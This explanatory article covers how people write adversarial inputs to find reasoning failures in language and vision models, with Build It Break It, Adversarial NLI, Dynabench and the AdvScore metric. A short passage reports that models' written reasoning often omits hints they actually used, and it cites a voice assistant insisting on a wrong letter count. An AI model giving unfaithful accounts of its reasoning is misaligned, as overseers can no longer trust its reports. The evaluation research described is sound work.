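# Human-written adversarial inputs: how people find reasoning failures in machine learning models

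## What an adversarial input is and what the writer can see

An adversarial input is a question, statement or image that someone has written or edited so that a machine learning model answers it wrongly, although a correct answer exists. People write these inputs because standard tests often overestimate models' abilities. A model can reach human-level scores on a fixed set of test questions and still fail on an easy question outside that set. Someone who can question the model and see its answers has a good chance of finding such a question.

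The *writer* is the person who composes or edits the input, whether a paid crowdworker, a hobbyist or an expert, and the *target model* is the model the writer is trying to make fail. In *black-box probing* the writer sees only the model's output, such as its answers, probabilities or written reasoning. In *white-box elicitation* the writer also sees information from inside the model, such as activations (the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output) or gradients (which measure how much the output would shift if one of those numbers changed slightly). Jailbreaking differs because it aims to get past restrictions on what a model may output, whereas the writer of an adversarial input asks a fair question and hopes for a wrong answer.

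### Editing an input and composing one

Adversarial inputs first drew wide attention in computer vision. In 2013 researchers found an effective way to make a neural network misclassify a photograph by changing its pixels, often by amounts too small for a person to notice. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology report of the US standards agency NIST, still reflects that origin. It defines an adversarial example as a "modified testing sample" that makes a model misclassify or misbehave, so a question written from scratch does not count. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), which describes a web platform where people write inputs against live models, uses a wider definition that includes both modified and new inputs. An input is adversarial if the target model gets it wrong and another person would not.

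The difference between editing an existing input and composing a new one matters mainly for how people know the right answer. An edited input keeps the original's answer as long as the edit doesn't change anything the answer depends on. A composed input has no original, so the writer has to supply the answer and other people have to confirm it.

An edited photograph that looks the same as the original almost always has the same correct label, but in text a reader can see every changed word, and changing one word can change the correct answer. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) therefore defines a successful edit by more than the model's error. If a model F gets an input x right, an edited version x′ succeeds when F gets x′ wrong and the pair (x, x′) meets a set of constraints. These are of four kinds: the meaning stays the same,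 the grammar stays sound, the two strings of characters stay close, and a reader would not suspect tampering. Changing Shakespeare's "summer's day" to "winter's day" is a small, grammatical edit, but it fails because it changes the meaning. An edit that keeps the meaning can still change the correct answer. For example, if the task is to tell modern from early modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" does so.

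Programs that edit text automatically often break these constraints. Morris and colleagues examined two that swap words for synonyms until a classifier of film reviews changes its verdict. One of them, TextFooler, changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier then called the review negative, which was arguably correct. Human judges rated whether the edits preserved meaning on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 meant "agree", and the two programs averaged 3.28 and 2.70. Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's filters until judges broadly agreed that the edits preserved meaning and a grammar checker found no new errors. Its success rate fell from 85–95%, depending on the dataset, to 5–15%. The stricter filters probably rejected some fair edits too, but a fall of more than 70 points suggests that many of the earlier successes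 were damaged sentences.

Longer texts are even harder to paraphrase automatically. In *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) tried a paraphrasing network on paragraph-length trivia questions and got a valid paraphrase 3% of the time, which is one reason they used trivia writers instead.

People are not automatically better at word substitution, though. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers follow the same rules as the programs. They could replace single words in a film review but not add or delete any, and they had to keep the sentiment. The workers changed the model's classification of about half of 170 reviews. Independent raters then found that only 58% of those successful edits had kept the original sentiment, against 93% for TextFooler. This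 does not quite contradict the finding of Morris and colleagues, since a long review can stay recognisably negative while individual sentences in it become nonsense. But the case for human writers has to rest on what they do with more freedom, such as bringing in an idiom, world knowledge or a second step of reasoning, rather than on their skill at swapping synonyms.

### Build It Break It

*Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) describes an early attempt to use that freedom, a 2017 contest called "Build It Break It, The Language Edition". Teams of "builders" first made systems for a language task, mainly deciding whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. Teams of "breakers" then looked at the systems' predictions on some development sentences and wrote test items. Finally, the builders ran their systems on those items.

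Breakers had to produce *minimal pairs*, each consisting of a sentence from the supplied data and a copy with a targeted change. The organisers' example pairs "I love this movie!" with "I'm mad for this movie!", which a crude system might mark as negative because of the word "mad". A pair broke a system only if the system got one sentence right and the other wrong, because a failure on just one sentence points to the change between them, while a failure on both reveals little about why the system failed.

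Each of the six sentiment systems broke on between 24% and 29% of the pairs. One pair broke all six by changing the description of a film from "a little too willing" to indulge itself to "just willing enough", which turns a complaint into mild praise. The organisers scored each team by multiplying the share of its pairs that broke a system by that system's ordinary accuracy, then averaging over the systems. The teams from Utrecht and Ohio State, which chose their changes by linguistic analysis, scored 31.2 and 28.7. Two teams that generated most of their changes by program scored 19.3 and 7.5. Four teams are too few to show whether people do better than programs in general, but the teams that used linguistic analysis did score higher, as one would expect given the trouble with automatic editing.

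The breakers never had a live model to test drafts on. They worked from a list of past predictions and their own hunches about what would be difficult, so Wallace and colleagues cite the contest as an example of writing independently of a model. The breakers also supplied the correct answers to their own items. When Ettinger and colleagues reread the items, they found some of these answers questionable and recommended that outsiders check the answers in future contests.

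### The tasks

In *question answering*, the model either selects part of a supplied passage as its answer or answers from what it has learned. The 2017 contest had a small task of the first kind. One example pairs the question "Who beat someone?" with a sentence saying that the club UCD finished the 2006 championship as Dublin champions "by beating St Vincents in the final". The answer is UCD. If a breaker changes "by beating" to "when they beat", the answer is still UCD, but a weak system may well answer "they".

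In *natural language inference*, a model is given a text and a second statement, and must decide whether the text entails the statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, explained the task to crowdworkers with the caption "Two dogs are running through a field." The caption entails that there are animals outdoors, leaves open whether some puppies are running to catch a stick, and contradicts the statement that the pets are sitting on a couch. In an adversarial example from *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), the text describes melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons, and the writer's statement is that melee weapons are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat. The text contradicts this statement, but the model answered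 that the text entailed it.

In *visual question answering*, the input is an image and a question about it. Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, describe three models that correctly counted two cats in a photograph. But when asked for the brand of the television, which was LG, one model answered Sony and the other two answered Samsung. In another photograph, a cat wears a tie with four cartoon drawings on it. Two of the models counted one drawing, and the other counted two.

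### What the writer can see

The least a writer can see is the model's answer. Sheng and colleagues had writers type a question, read the model's answer and judge for themselves whether it was wrong.

Many classifiers also return a probability for each possible answer, so the writer can see whether a failed attempt came close. If a rewording lowers the probability of the right answer from 99% to 60%, similar changes are worth trying, even though the model still answers correctly.

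Probabilities also make it possible to compute things the model never reports. The most common is a *word-importance score*, an estimate of how much one word contributes to the prediction. Write f(x) for the probability that the model gives its chosen answer on input x. The score of word i is then

f(x) − f(x with word i removed).

A large positive score means the model relies heavily on that word. Scoring every word in a twenty-word sentence takes twenty-one queries and no knowledge of the model's internals. Mozes and colleagues showed their crowdworkers scores of this kind, computed by replacing each word in turn with a token the model did not know, and described the set-up as black-box.

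The same quantity has a second derivation that does require the insides. A neural network turns each word into a list of numbers, its embedding vᵢ. Wallace and colleagues took the gradient of f with respect to that vector and multiplied the two together:

∂f/∂vᵢ · vᵢ.

This is a first-order approximation, which treats f as a straight line near the current input. It estimates how far f would fall if the word's vector went to zero, which is roughly what removing the word does. One backward pass through the network scores all the words at once, so this takes much less computation than removing them one by one, but it requires access to the model's weights.

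The two scores can look identical on the writer's screen, both appearing as a sentence with some words highlighted. Dynabench's interface shows label probabilities and, behind an "inspect model" button, gradient-based word scores. Whether a writer is working black-box or white-box therefore depends on how the highlighting was computed, and the writer may have no way of telling.

Published definitions disagree on how to classify access to a model's output probabilities. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, put it in an intermediate "grey-box" class, while Vassilev and colleagues count it as ordinary query access.

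| What the writer sees | What it takes to produce | Casper and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | One query | Black-box | Black-box |
| Probabilities | One query, if the model returns them | Grey-box | Black-box |
| Word scores from removing words | One extra query per word | Grey-box | Black-box |
| Word scores from gradients | The model's weights | White-box | Grey-box if the training data stay hidden, otherwise white-box |

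*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a scheme for investigating AI incidents, defines the categories differently again. It uses "grey-box" to mean access to a deployed system's logs, prompts and records of tool use, but to nothing inside the network. Because definitions vary, it is worth checking what information a study's writers had when it calls itself black-box or white-box. For human-written inputs, the most useful distinction is whether that information could have come from queries alone.

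Many current language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which fits awkwardly on this scale. A writer who reads it is still doing black-box probing, because the model generates the reasoning just as it generates the answer, even though it reads like a view of the inside. The reasoning is also not a reliable record of how the model got to its answer. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) warns that it may leave out or distort information that influenced the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers put a hint in the prompt, and models often used the hint to answer without mentioning it. Sometimes a model keeps producing reasoning long after it has settled on its answer. The same review notes that the reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to get the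 answer, so a writer should probably trust it more on a long calculation than on a question the model could answer immediately.

A writer can sensibly use a model's written reasoning as a source of guesses to test. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of training language models for self-consistency, describes a suitable check, in which the writer changes the factor given as decisive in the reasoning, runs the model again and sees whether its behaviour changes as the reasoning implies it should. This check requires only queries, whereas comparing the reasoning with the network's internal states, as *Verbalising Model's Computation* does, requires white-box access.

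### The loop

Whatever the writer can see, the work usually follows the same cycle. The writer drafts an input, runs the model on it, revises it, and submits the version that fools the model, which other people then verify. The 2017 contest had no live model for writers to test their drafts on.

A writer can start from existing text instead of composing an input from scratch. For a sentiment task on Dynabench, Kiela and colleagues gave some workers a sentence from a real review to edit and asked others to invent one. The workers who edited generally made substantial changes, so in practice human editing is not sharply distinct from composing. The edited sentences were also more linguistically varied than the invented ones.

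A person or a program also has to decide immediately whether the model got it wrong. In natural language inference, the writer works towards a label fixed in advance, so software can compare that label with the model's prediction. In question answering on a passage, software measures how many words the model's answer shares with the writer's and counts a low overlap as a failure. In the visual task, the writer decides whether the model's answer is wrong.

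Sheng and colleagues asked people to write questions about images that would fool the system that had won the 2020 visual question answering challenge. A writer kept asking about an image until a question fooled the model or at least ten had failed, but could give up after three failures. Two other people then looked at the image, the question and the model's answer and judged whether the answer was really wrong, with a third person breaking ties. They also judged whether the question was a valid one to ask about that image. Writers took about five tries and four minutes on average to find a question that passed these checks.

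The writers claimed to have fooled the model with 33,074 of the 75,669 questions, a *fooling rate* of 43.7%. The checkers confirmed 28,522 of these, or 37.7% of all questions. Each is a *verified failure*, a model error on an input whose correct answer other people have confirmed. The checkers did not confirm roughly one claim in seven, even though the writers could see the image and examine it with a magnifying tool.

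## When a wrong answer counts as a reasoning failure

Checkers can confirm that a model's answer is wrong, but that alone doesn't make it a failure of reasoning. The model may have lacked a fact, misread a picture or slipped on a question it usually gets right. A wrong answer is a valid reasoning failure when four conditions hold:

1. The *gold answer*, the one that scorers treat as correct, is right.
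2. Capable people who work on the question independently agree on that answer.
3. The model had the facts it needed, from the input or from its training.
4. The error recurs when someone asks again.

Faulty questions and answer keys can account for most of a model's apparent errors. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) wanted tests on which every wrong answer would point to a fault in the model. They took samples from fifteen older benchmarks (standard test sets) and reread every question that at least one of several leading models had missed. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that contradicted themselves, allowed several answers or left out something essential. On most of the fifteen, bad questions and wrong keys explained more than half of the models' apparent errors. One bad question, "What isn't the gender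 income inequality in Bahrain?", arose when a crowdworker changed "is" to "isn't" in an existing question.

Real failures remained after the clean-up. In one question, someone without a spoon stirs coffee with a pen, which turns out to be a bad idea because "it got full of ink". Most of the models, current as of January 2025, answered that "it" was the pen. The sentence contains everything needed to answer, and few readers would dispute that "it" is the coffee.

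Wrong keys can also be found statistically. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used the answers of 114 models to search seven benchmarks for items on which stronger models matched the key less often than weaker ones did. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had wrong keys, according to a language model that weighed the opinions of several others. In one item, the answer keyed as better stated that women in Japan are expected to take the lead in business meetings.

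This method can't replace human checking of adversarial inputs, because a question that misleads strong models more than weak ones produces the same pattern as a wrong answer key. Questions written by experts need checking too. Humanity's Last Exam, which specialists wrote, has had errors in its answer key.

### Hard cases

Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, give "What is a capital of Georgia?" as an example of an ill-posed question. It has two good answers, Atlanta for the US state and Tbilisi for the country. If the answer key lists only Tbilisi and the model answers Atlanta, the agreement condition fails, because capable people would not all choose Tbilisi. Adding Atlanta to the key repairs the question.

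Checkers can miss this kind of fault. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) classes almost the same question as "knowledge-dependent", presumably because only a reader who knows of both Georgias will notice the problem. Two or three checkers from the same country could all approve it. Different answers don't prove that a question is ambiguous, either. "Rome", "Italy" and "Europe" are all correct answers to "Where is the Colosseum?" It is reasonable to fault a model for not asking which Georgia the questioner meant, but that complaint concerns how the model handles unclear requests, which an answer key that lists one city can't measure.

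A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. All four conditions can hold here, since anyone who checks the sum will agree on five cents. A model that keeps answering ten cents has therefore failed at reasoning. But the question is hardly adversarial in Kiela and colleagues' sense, because another person might well get it wrong too.

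The disagreement is about whose performance sets the standard. In *AUDITA*, Kabir, Kurdydyk and colleagues (2026) tested people from quiz communities on trivia questions about sound clips. Participants averaged 32%, but the best in each category reached 69%, which shows that most of the questions were answerable.

When even good participants fail, it helps to ask them whether the question could be answered. *EgoIntent* (2026), a benchmark about what a person is doing, why, and what comes next, asked three raters this about each of 320 samples. It then recomputed the human and model scores using only the samples that most raters considered answerable. If people do much better on those samples, some of their earlier errors came from flaws in the benchmark.

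If a model hasn't learned an obscure fact, such as when a university was founded, it will get the answer wrong however well it reasons, so the error isn't a reasoning failure. But it is hard to define what it means for a model to have a fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes facts that a model has stored from facts it can recall. Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts tested, but failed to recall 26–34% of them when answering directly. When the models could reason before answering, they failed on 11–12%.

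On a strict view, the model is at fault if it fails to use a fact it has stored. On a more lenient view, a fact the model can't retrieve is no more use to it than one it never learned. A writer can avoid much of this argument by adding the fact to the question and asking again. If the model then answers correctly, its reasoning was probably sound.

People disagree most about whether miscounting letters is a reasoning failure. Language models receive text as *tokens*, chunks that may be whole words or parts of words. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, models long failed to count the r's in "strawberry" because they never received the word as a sequence of letters. If so, they lacked the information they needed.

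*Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that reading words as tokens need not prevent a model from counting letters. The number of r's in a word is the sum of the r's in its tokens, so a model that had learned the spelling of every token could add them up. Some models do seem to represent the right count internally, even when they answer wrongly. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied open models of 2 to 9 billion parameters that did little better than chance at telling whether a letter occurred once, twice or three times. Yet simple classifiers trained on the models' activations could read off the right count. This alone proves little, because a classifier can pick up information that a model never uses. But when Datta and colleagues swapped activations between prompts, they found that parts of the last layers were making the models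 less likely to output the right count.

Outside evidence also counts against tokens as the main cause of counting errors. Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, asked seven models to count letters in strings of four to ten characters. Success had almost no correlation with the number of tokens in a word (−0.05 on average), and correlated more strongly with the true count (−0.31) and the word's length (−0.21). Tokens mattered more when models had to find a letter's position, and longer tokens were associated with more errors on that task. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, found that small models also miscount whole words repeated in a list, and ruled out tokenization as the reason.

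Most of this evidence comes from small or older models, but it supports treating a miscount as a real failure, especially if the model has already spelled the word out. In a video from September 2026, ChatGPT's voice mode spelled "seventeen" letter by letter and kept insisting that it had three e's. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) reports that, according to an OpenAI employee, the voice mode was running an older model than GPT-6.

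When the models of Sheng and colleagues counted one or two cartoon drawings on a tie that had four, they may not have made out the drawings. If so, they reasoned from wrong facts. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) separated perception from reasoning by running them as two stages. In one set of 38 errors on Bongard-LOGO, a collection of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from example drawings, 32 were errors of perception and six were errors of reasoning. Someone who wants a system to answer questions about photographs will still count all 38 as failures, since seeing is part of the job, but only the six are evidence about the system's reasoning.

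Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. If a model gets a question wrong 10% of the time, a writer who asks it ten times has a 65% chance of seeing at least one error. Whether that error counts as a reasoning failure depends on the purpose of the test. If the purpose is to find out whether the model can solve the problem, nine right answers out of ten show that it can. Vendrow and colleagues call a model reliable only if it is always or nearly always right on clear questions, and by that standard a 10% error rate on an easy question is a failure. A single transcript can't support either conclusion because it doesn't show the error rate. Turning the randomness off, as Uzan and Pinter did, makes the answers more repeatable but also hides the rate.

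An error can also recur across similar questions, which is more informative than recurring on one. Several models that Vendrow and colleagues tested gave the first of two events more than 85% of the time when asked for the second. Models can also stop failing a well-known question but still fail similar ones. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that in November 2025 leading models counted the r's in "strawberry" correctly but still made mistakes on small variations, such as a misspelling with an extra r.

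### Item response theory

The four conditions apply to one error at a time. To score a whole set of questions, Sung and colleagues built AdvScore, which compares how well skilled people and skilled models answer them.

Raw success rates are a poor way to tell hard questions from flawed ones. Half the respondents may miss a question because it is fairly hard, or because the answer key contains only one of two good answers. *Item response theory*, a method from educational testing, distinguishes the two cases by looking at who gets the question right. Stronger respondents will mostly succeed on a question that is merely hard and weaker ones will mostly fail, whereas skill may make little difference if the question is ambiguous.

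The two-parameter version of the theory gives the probability p that a respondent answers a question correctly as

p = σ(γ(β − θ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here β is the respondent's skill, θ is the question's difficulty, and γ is its *discriminability*, which sets how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with skill. A respondent whose skill equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. One extra unit of skill raises that to 73% if γ is 1 and to 95% if γ is 3. If γ is 0, everyone has a 50% chance, which is roughly what Sung and colleagues expect for the Georgia question. Software estimates all three together from a table of who got which questions right.

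Letting discriminability (γ) vary between questions seems worthwhile. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fitted the model to eight benchmarks and found that discriminability differed about tenfold among the questions in each one. Adding parameters for lucky guesses and careless slips rarely improved the fit.

However, the model can treat an ambiguous question as a very difficult one. If the answer key has Tbilisi but nearly everyone answers Atlanta, success is rare at every level of skill, as it would be on a very difficult question. Land and Bikel address this by adding a ceiling, the chance that even an arbitrarily strong model matches the key. A person still has to check any question with a low ceiling, because the key may be wrong, the question may be ambiguous, or it may be too hard for every current model.

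### How AdvScore works

The core of AdvScore is the margin μ, the gap between skilled humans and skilled models on a question:

μ = σ(γ(β_H − θ)) − σ(γ(β_M − θ)).

Sung and colleagues compute β_H by averaging the skill of the people who are above the human average. They compute β_M from the models in the same way. A positive margin means the question is easier for skilled people than for skilled models.

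They then divide the margin by 1 + δ, where δ measures how much human experts disagree. It is the mean deviation of the experts' probabilities of answering correctly. Experts are either people chosen for their expertise or crowdworkers whose skill is more than one standard deviation above average.

The last part is a bonus, κ, for questions that separate strong respondents from weak ones. At each level of skill, a question provides an amount of information equal to γ²p(1 − p), which is largest where the outcome is most uncertain. Adding this up over all levels of skill gives simply γ, so the bonus reduces to

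κ = 1 − e^(−γ),

which runs from 0 for a question that doesn't discriminate at all towards 1 for one that discriminates sharply. The full score of a question is

AdvScore = μ/(1 + δ) × (1 + κ),

and a dataset's score is the average over its questions.

### AdvQA and its scores

Sung and colleagues collected the AdvQA dataset through two contests. In spring 2023, five members of the trivia community wrote 399 questions in an interface that displayed live answers from retrieval systems and small language models and highlighted influential words, which it found by altering the input. An editor revised and filtered the questions. Eight teams of three or four trivia experts then played against models in tournaments, giving 780 answers. They also flagged faulty questions, which left 182 questions in the dataset. Answers from 165 crowdworkers brought the total to 1,839. One question required naming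 the president of the country that the second letter of "BRICS" stands for. People answered Putin, while GPT-4 answered Russia.

AdvQA has an average margin of 0.17, disagreement of 0.08 and discriminability of 0.93, so the formula gives 0.17/1.08 × 1.93 ≈ 0.30. The reported score is 0.31, and the difference probably comes from rounding and from averaging question by question.

Three other datasets already had human answers or were small enough that human answers could be collected. TrickMe contains the trivia questions from Wallace and colleagues, and FM2 contains claims to fact-check, which people wrote as part of a game. Bamboogle contains general-knowledge questions that take two steps to answer, such as naming the capital of the second-largest US state.

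| Dataset | AdvScore | Margin μ | Disagreement δ | Discriminability κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| TrickMe | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| FM2 | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Bamboogle | −0.21 | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 |

These figures come from the paper's main results table. Some figures in the running text differ, such as a margin of 0.13 for TrickMe. The negative scores mean skilled models did better than skilled people, so FM2 and Bamboogle no longer work as adversarial datasets for these models.

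Sung and colleagues also recomputed the scores for each year from 2020 to 2024, adding models as they came out. TrickMe's score started highest and fell sharply, while AdvQA's declined least. Bamboogle's and FM2's scores have been negative since 2022. The 2020 scores are a weak baseline because the only model listed for that year is DPR, a system for retrieving passages. AdvQA's writers also worked three years later, and their interface included DPR.

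All ten models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and the strongest was GPT-4. The 0.31 therefore describes models that are now well out of date, and nobody appears to have published AdvScores for newer ones. The nearest later work is AUDITA, which shares a senior author with AdvScore and applies plain item response theory to 18 audio models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kabir and colleagues estimated average skill at about 0.05 for people and −2.9 for models. Some of that gap may have little to do with hearing or reasoning, because the models averaged 16% on the four-option multiple-choice version, where random guessing would give 25%.

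### What the score misses

The discount for disagreement has less effect than its name suggests. δ is calculated from fitted probabilities, not the experts' actual answers, so it is zero for a question with γ = 0, where every expert has the same 50% chance of being right. Such a question scores zero only because its margin is zero. Since δ can't exceed 0.5, the discount never removes more than a third of the score. One AdvQA question asks for the colour of the sky in Aivazovsky's painting *The Ninth Wave*, with orange as the answer. Sung and colleagues point out that the painting has several hues, yet the discount lowered the question's score by only about a tenth, to 0.188.

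Because the margin uses a single skill value for each respondent and γ is always positive, skilled people come out ahead of skilled models on either every question in a fitted dataset or none. Consistent with this, every AdvQA question scored above zero. On Bamboogle, 45% of people and 17% of models gave the correct founding date of the university where plutonium was discovered, but the question scored −0.365. Sung and colleagues take this as a sign that raw success rates are misleading. It could equally mean that a single skill value is too coarse to describe people and models that are good at different things. Either way, AdvScore is safer for comparing datasets than for identifying individual failures.

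It also doesn't test whether the model had the facts or whether the error recurs. A question that trivia experts can answer and models can't will score well even if it requires no reasoning. Most AdvQA questions aren't like that. Of the 182 questions, 107 are labeled as multi-step reasoning or as combining several clues, and ten as specialist knowledge.

The main practical obstacle is a shortage of human answers. *Do great minds think alike?* (2024) found only one open question-answering dataset that records many players of varying expertise. Live contests help but yield little data. Those that Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) held for *GRACE*, a benchmark of how well confidence matches accuracy, produced 1,749 data points. There are also too few models for this purpose. According to *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), estimates for individual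 questions can be much less precise with tens or hundreds of models than with the large human samples used in educational testing, and AdvScore used ten models.

The result also depends on which humans answer. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes that all the parameters may change when a very different group takes the test. Trivia teams and crowdworkers answered AdvQA, but only crowdworkers answered Bamboogle, so some of the gap between 0.31 and −0.21 may reflect the people rather than the questions. AdvQA would probably have scored lower with crowdworkers alone.

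## Black-box writing in rounds: Adversarial NLI and Dynabench

A set of inputs that fool one model goes out of date when a better model arrives. To keep up, Nie and colleagues collected inputs in rounds. Crowdworkers wrote natural language inference items that fooled a model, the researchers trained a stronger model partly on those items, and crowdworkers then tried to fool the new one. Three rounds produced the Adversarial NLI dataset, which first appeared in 2019.

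### One round, step by step

Each writer received a passage, usually a few sentences from Wikipedia, and a target label. The instructions described the labels as "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" or neither, given the passage. The writer wrote a statement (the hypothesis) that fit the target label, submitted it and saw the probability the model assigned to each label. If the model predicted the target label, the writer tried again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 in later rounds. If the model predicted another label, the writer explained why it had probably gone wrong.

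Two other people then labeled the item, and a third broke the tie if they disagreed. An item became a verified failure if two checkers agreed with the writer. If two checkers agreed on a different label, they overruled the writer, and the item could go only into the training data. The researchers discarded items on which nobody agreed. Writers earned a bonus for each verified failure, and pay rose from round to round as the work got harder.

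The test set contained only verified failures. The training data also included attempts the model had answered correctly, and nobody checked those. The researchers then trained a new model on all the data collected so far and began the next round with new passages.

One first-round passage described Roberto Javier Mora García, a Mexican newspaper editor, and mentioned his assassination. The writer had to produce a statement that the passage entailed, and wrote "Another individual laid waste to Roberto Javier Mora Garcia." The model classified the statement as neither entailed nor contradicted, but both checkers agreed with the writer. The inference is easy for a person because an assassination requires an assassin. The writer suspected that the model didn't recognise the phrase "laid waste to", which is plausible, since the phrase usually applies to cities and crops. If so, the item tests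 vocabulary more than reasoning. Replacing the phrase with "killed" and running the model again would have been a simple way to check.

The target models were versions of BERT and RoBERTa, language models from 2018 and 2019 that researchers commonly trained further for specific tasks. Tries and times in the table are per verified failure.

| Round | Target model | Error rate before checking | Verified error rate | Mean tries | Median seconds |
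|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One BERT model | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 | 125 |
| 2 | Several RoBERTa models | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 | 189 |
| 3 | Several RoBERTa models | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 | 157 |

The verified error rate fell by more than half after the first round, but the drop can't be attributed entirely to the extra training data, because the researchers also switched to a stronger model. The rate rose slightly in round three, probably because writers now also worked from news, fiction, instructions, and transcripts of trials and debates. On Wikipedia passages alone, the verified rate fell to 6.9% and the mean number of tries rose to 7.4.

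Apparent failures that checkers did not confirm made up about 11% of all items in the first round and 9% in the later ones. This share stayed fairly constant while real failures became rarer, so by rounds two and three about half of the apparent failures were unconfirmed. A writer's unchecked claim to have fooled the target model is therefore less reliable when the model is better.

### Why the first target model scores zero

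The BERT model from round one scored 0% on that round's test set because the researchers built the set entirely from items that this model got wrong. The score therefore doesn't measure how often the model fails in general. The same model scored 91% on the ordinary test set of SNLI, the corpus by Bowman and colleagues.

Another drawback of relying on a single target model is that writers may end up exploiting accidents of its training. Training a neural network starts from random numbers and uses the examples in random order, so two copies trained on the same data can give different answers in borderline cases. Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) measured this for question answering in *Beat the AI*. They retrained three target models, changing only the random elements. By design, the originals had answered none of the adversarial questions exactly right, but the new copies got between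 11% and 20% of them.

For rounds two and three, Nie and colleagues therefore trained several RoBERTa models from different random starting points and picked one at random for each attempt. An item had to fool only the model picked, so the group's score on the test set was no longer guaranteed to be zero. The group still scored only 19% in round two and 20% in round three, well below the 33% expected from random guessing, so the models evidently shared most of their failures.

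But the copies had the same design and the same training data, so this method couldn't filter out weaknesses specific to RoBERTa. After both models had trained on all the data, RoBERTa beat BERT by about five points on MNLI, an ordinary inference dataset. Its lead was less than one point on rounds two and three, where the writers had tried to fool RoBERTa.

Nie and colleagues also reserved some writers' items for testing only. A model trained on many items by the same people can learn their habits, such as using certain words in false statements, and score well without following the argument. Before training on any of the new data, RoBERTa scored about the same on the reserved writers' items (31.4%) as on the whole test set (31.1%). After training on all three rounds, it scored 49.7% on the reserved writers' items and 53.7% on the whole test set.

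Nie and colleagues considered such differences negligible. But BERT and a third model, XLNet, showed similar gaps of three to five points, and the reserved items had not been harder to begin with, so some of the improvement probably came from learning the writers' habits. In a further experiment that supports this, a version of RoBERTa trained and tested without the passages scored 46% on round two and 43% on round three, within three points of the version given the passages. Nie and colleagues took this as a sign of how difficult the items were, since the passages hardly helped the model. It also means that the statements alone contained a fair amount of information about the answers.

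### How a stronger target model changes the questions

Bartolo and colleagues ran the same task against three target models of increasing strength: BiDAF (an older reading-comprehension network), BERT and RoBERTa. All three had been trained on SQuAD, a standard set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Workers read a passage, wrote a question and highlighted the answer in the text.

Software compared the model's answer with the one the writer highlighted by computing their F1 score. This is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's words that appear in the writer's answer and the share of the writer's words that appear in the model's. If the writer highlights "New York City" and the model answers "New York", the shares are 1 and 2/3, and F1 is 0.8. A score above 0.4 counted as a win for the model.

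| Target model | Attempts that beat the model | Questions others could answer | Human F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 59.4% | 88.0% | 78.5 |
| BERT | 47.1% | 85.4% | 76.9 |
| RoBERTa | 44.0% | 82.6% | 73.7 |

The questions people wrote depended on the model they were trying to fool. In a sample of 100 SQuAD questions, the passage stated the answer to 57 in nearly the same words as the question. Among questions written against BiDAF, that number fell to 8. Against stronger models, people wrote more questions that required outside knowledge or a combination of several facts. Some types became rarer, such as comparisons, which made up 11% of the sample for BiDAF but only 1% for BERT and 3% for RoBERTa, probably because the newer models were better at them and writers stopped using them.

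People also found the questions harder as the target improved. This could mean writers had to ask more difficult questions or wrote more flawed ones. Bartolo and colleagues acknowledged that the two are hard to separate. Their check was lenient, since a question passed if just one of three other people gave a matching answer.

Questions written against a weak model soon became easier for stronger models. After training on SQuAD and all three new sets, RoBERTa reached an F1 of 74 on the questions written against BiDAF, close to the human score of 78.5, but only 53 on those written against RoBERTa.

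### Dynabench

In September 2020, Facebook's researchers opened Dynabench to the public. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) announced that both volunteers and paid workers could use it to try to fool current models. The announcement's example was a positive restaurant review that says the tacos are "to die for" and complains that it "stinks" not to be able to return soon. A model might well classify this review as negative.

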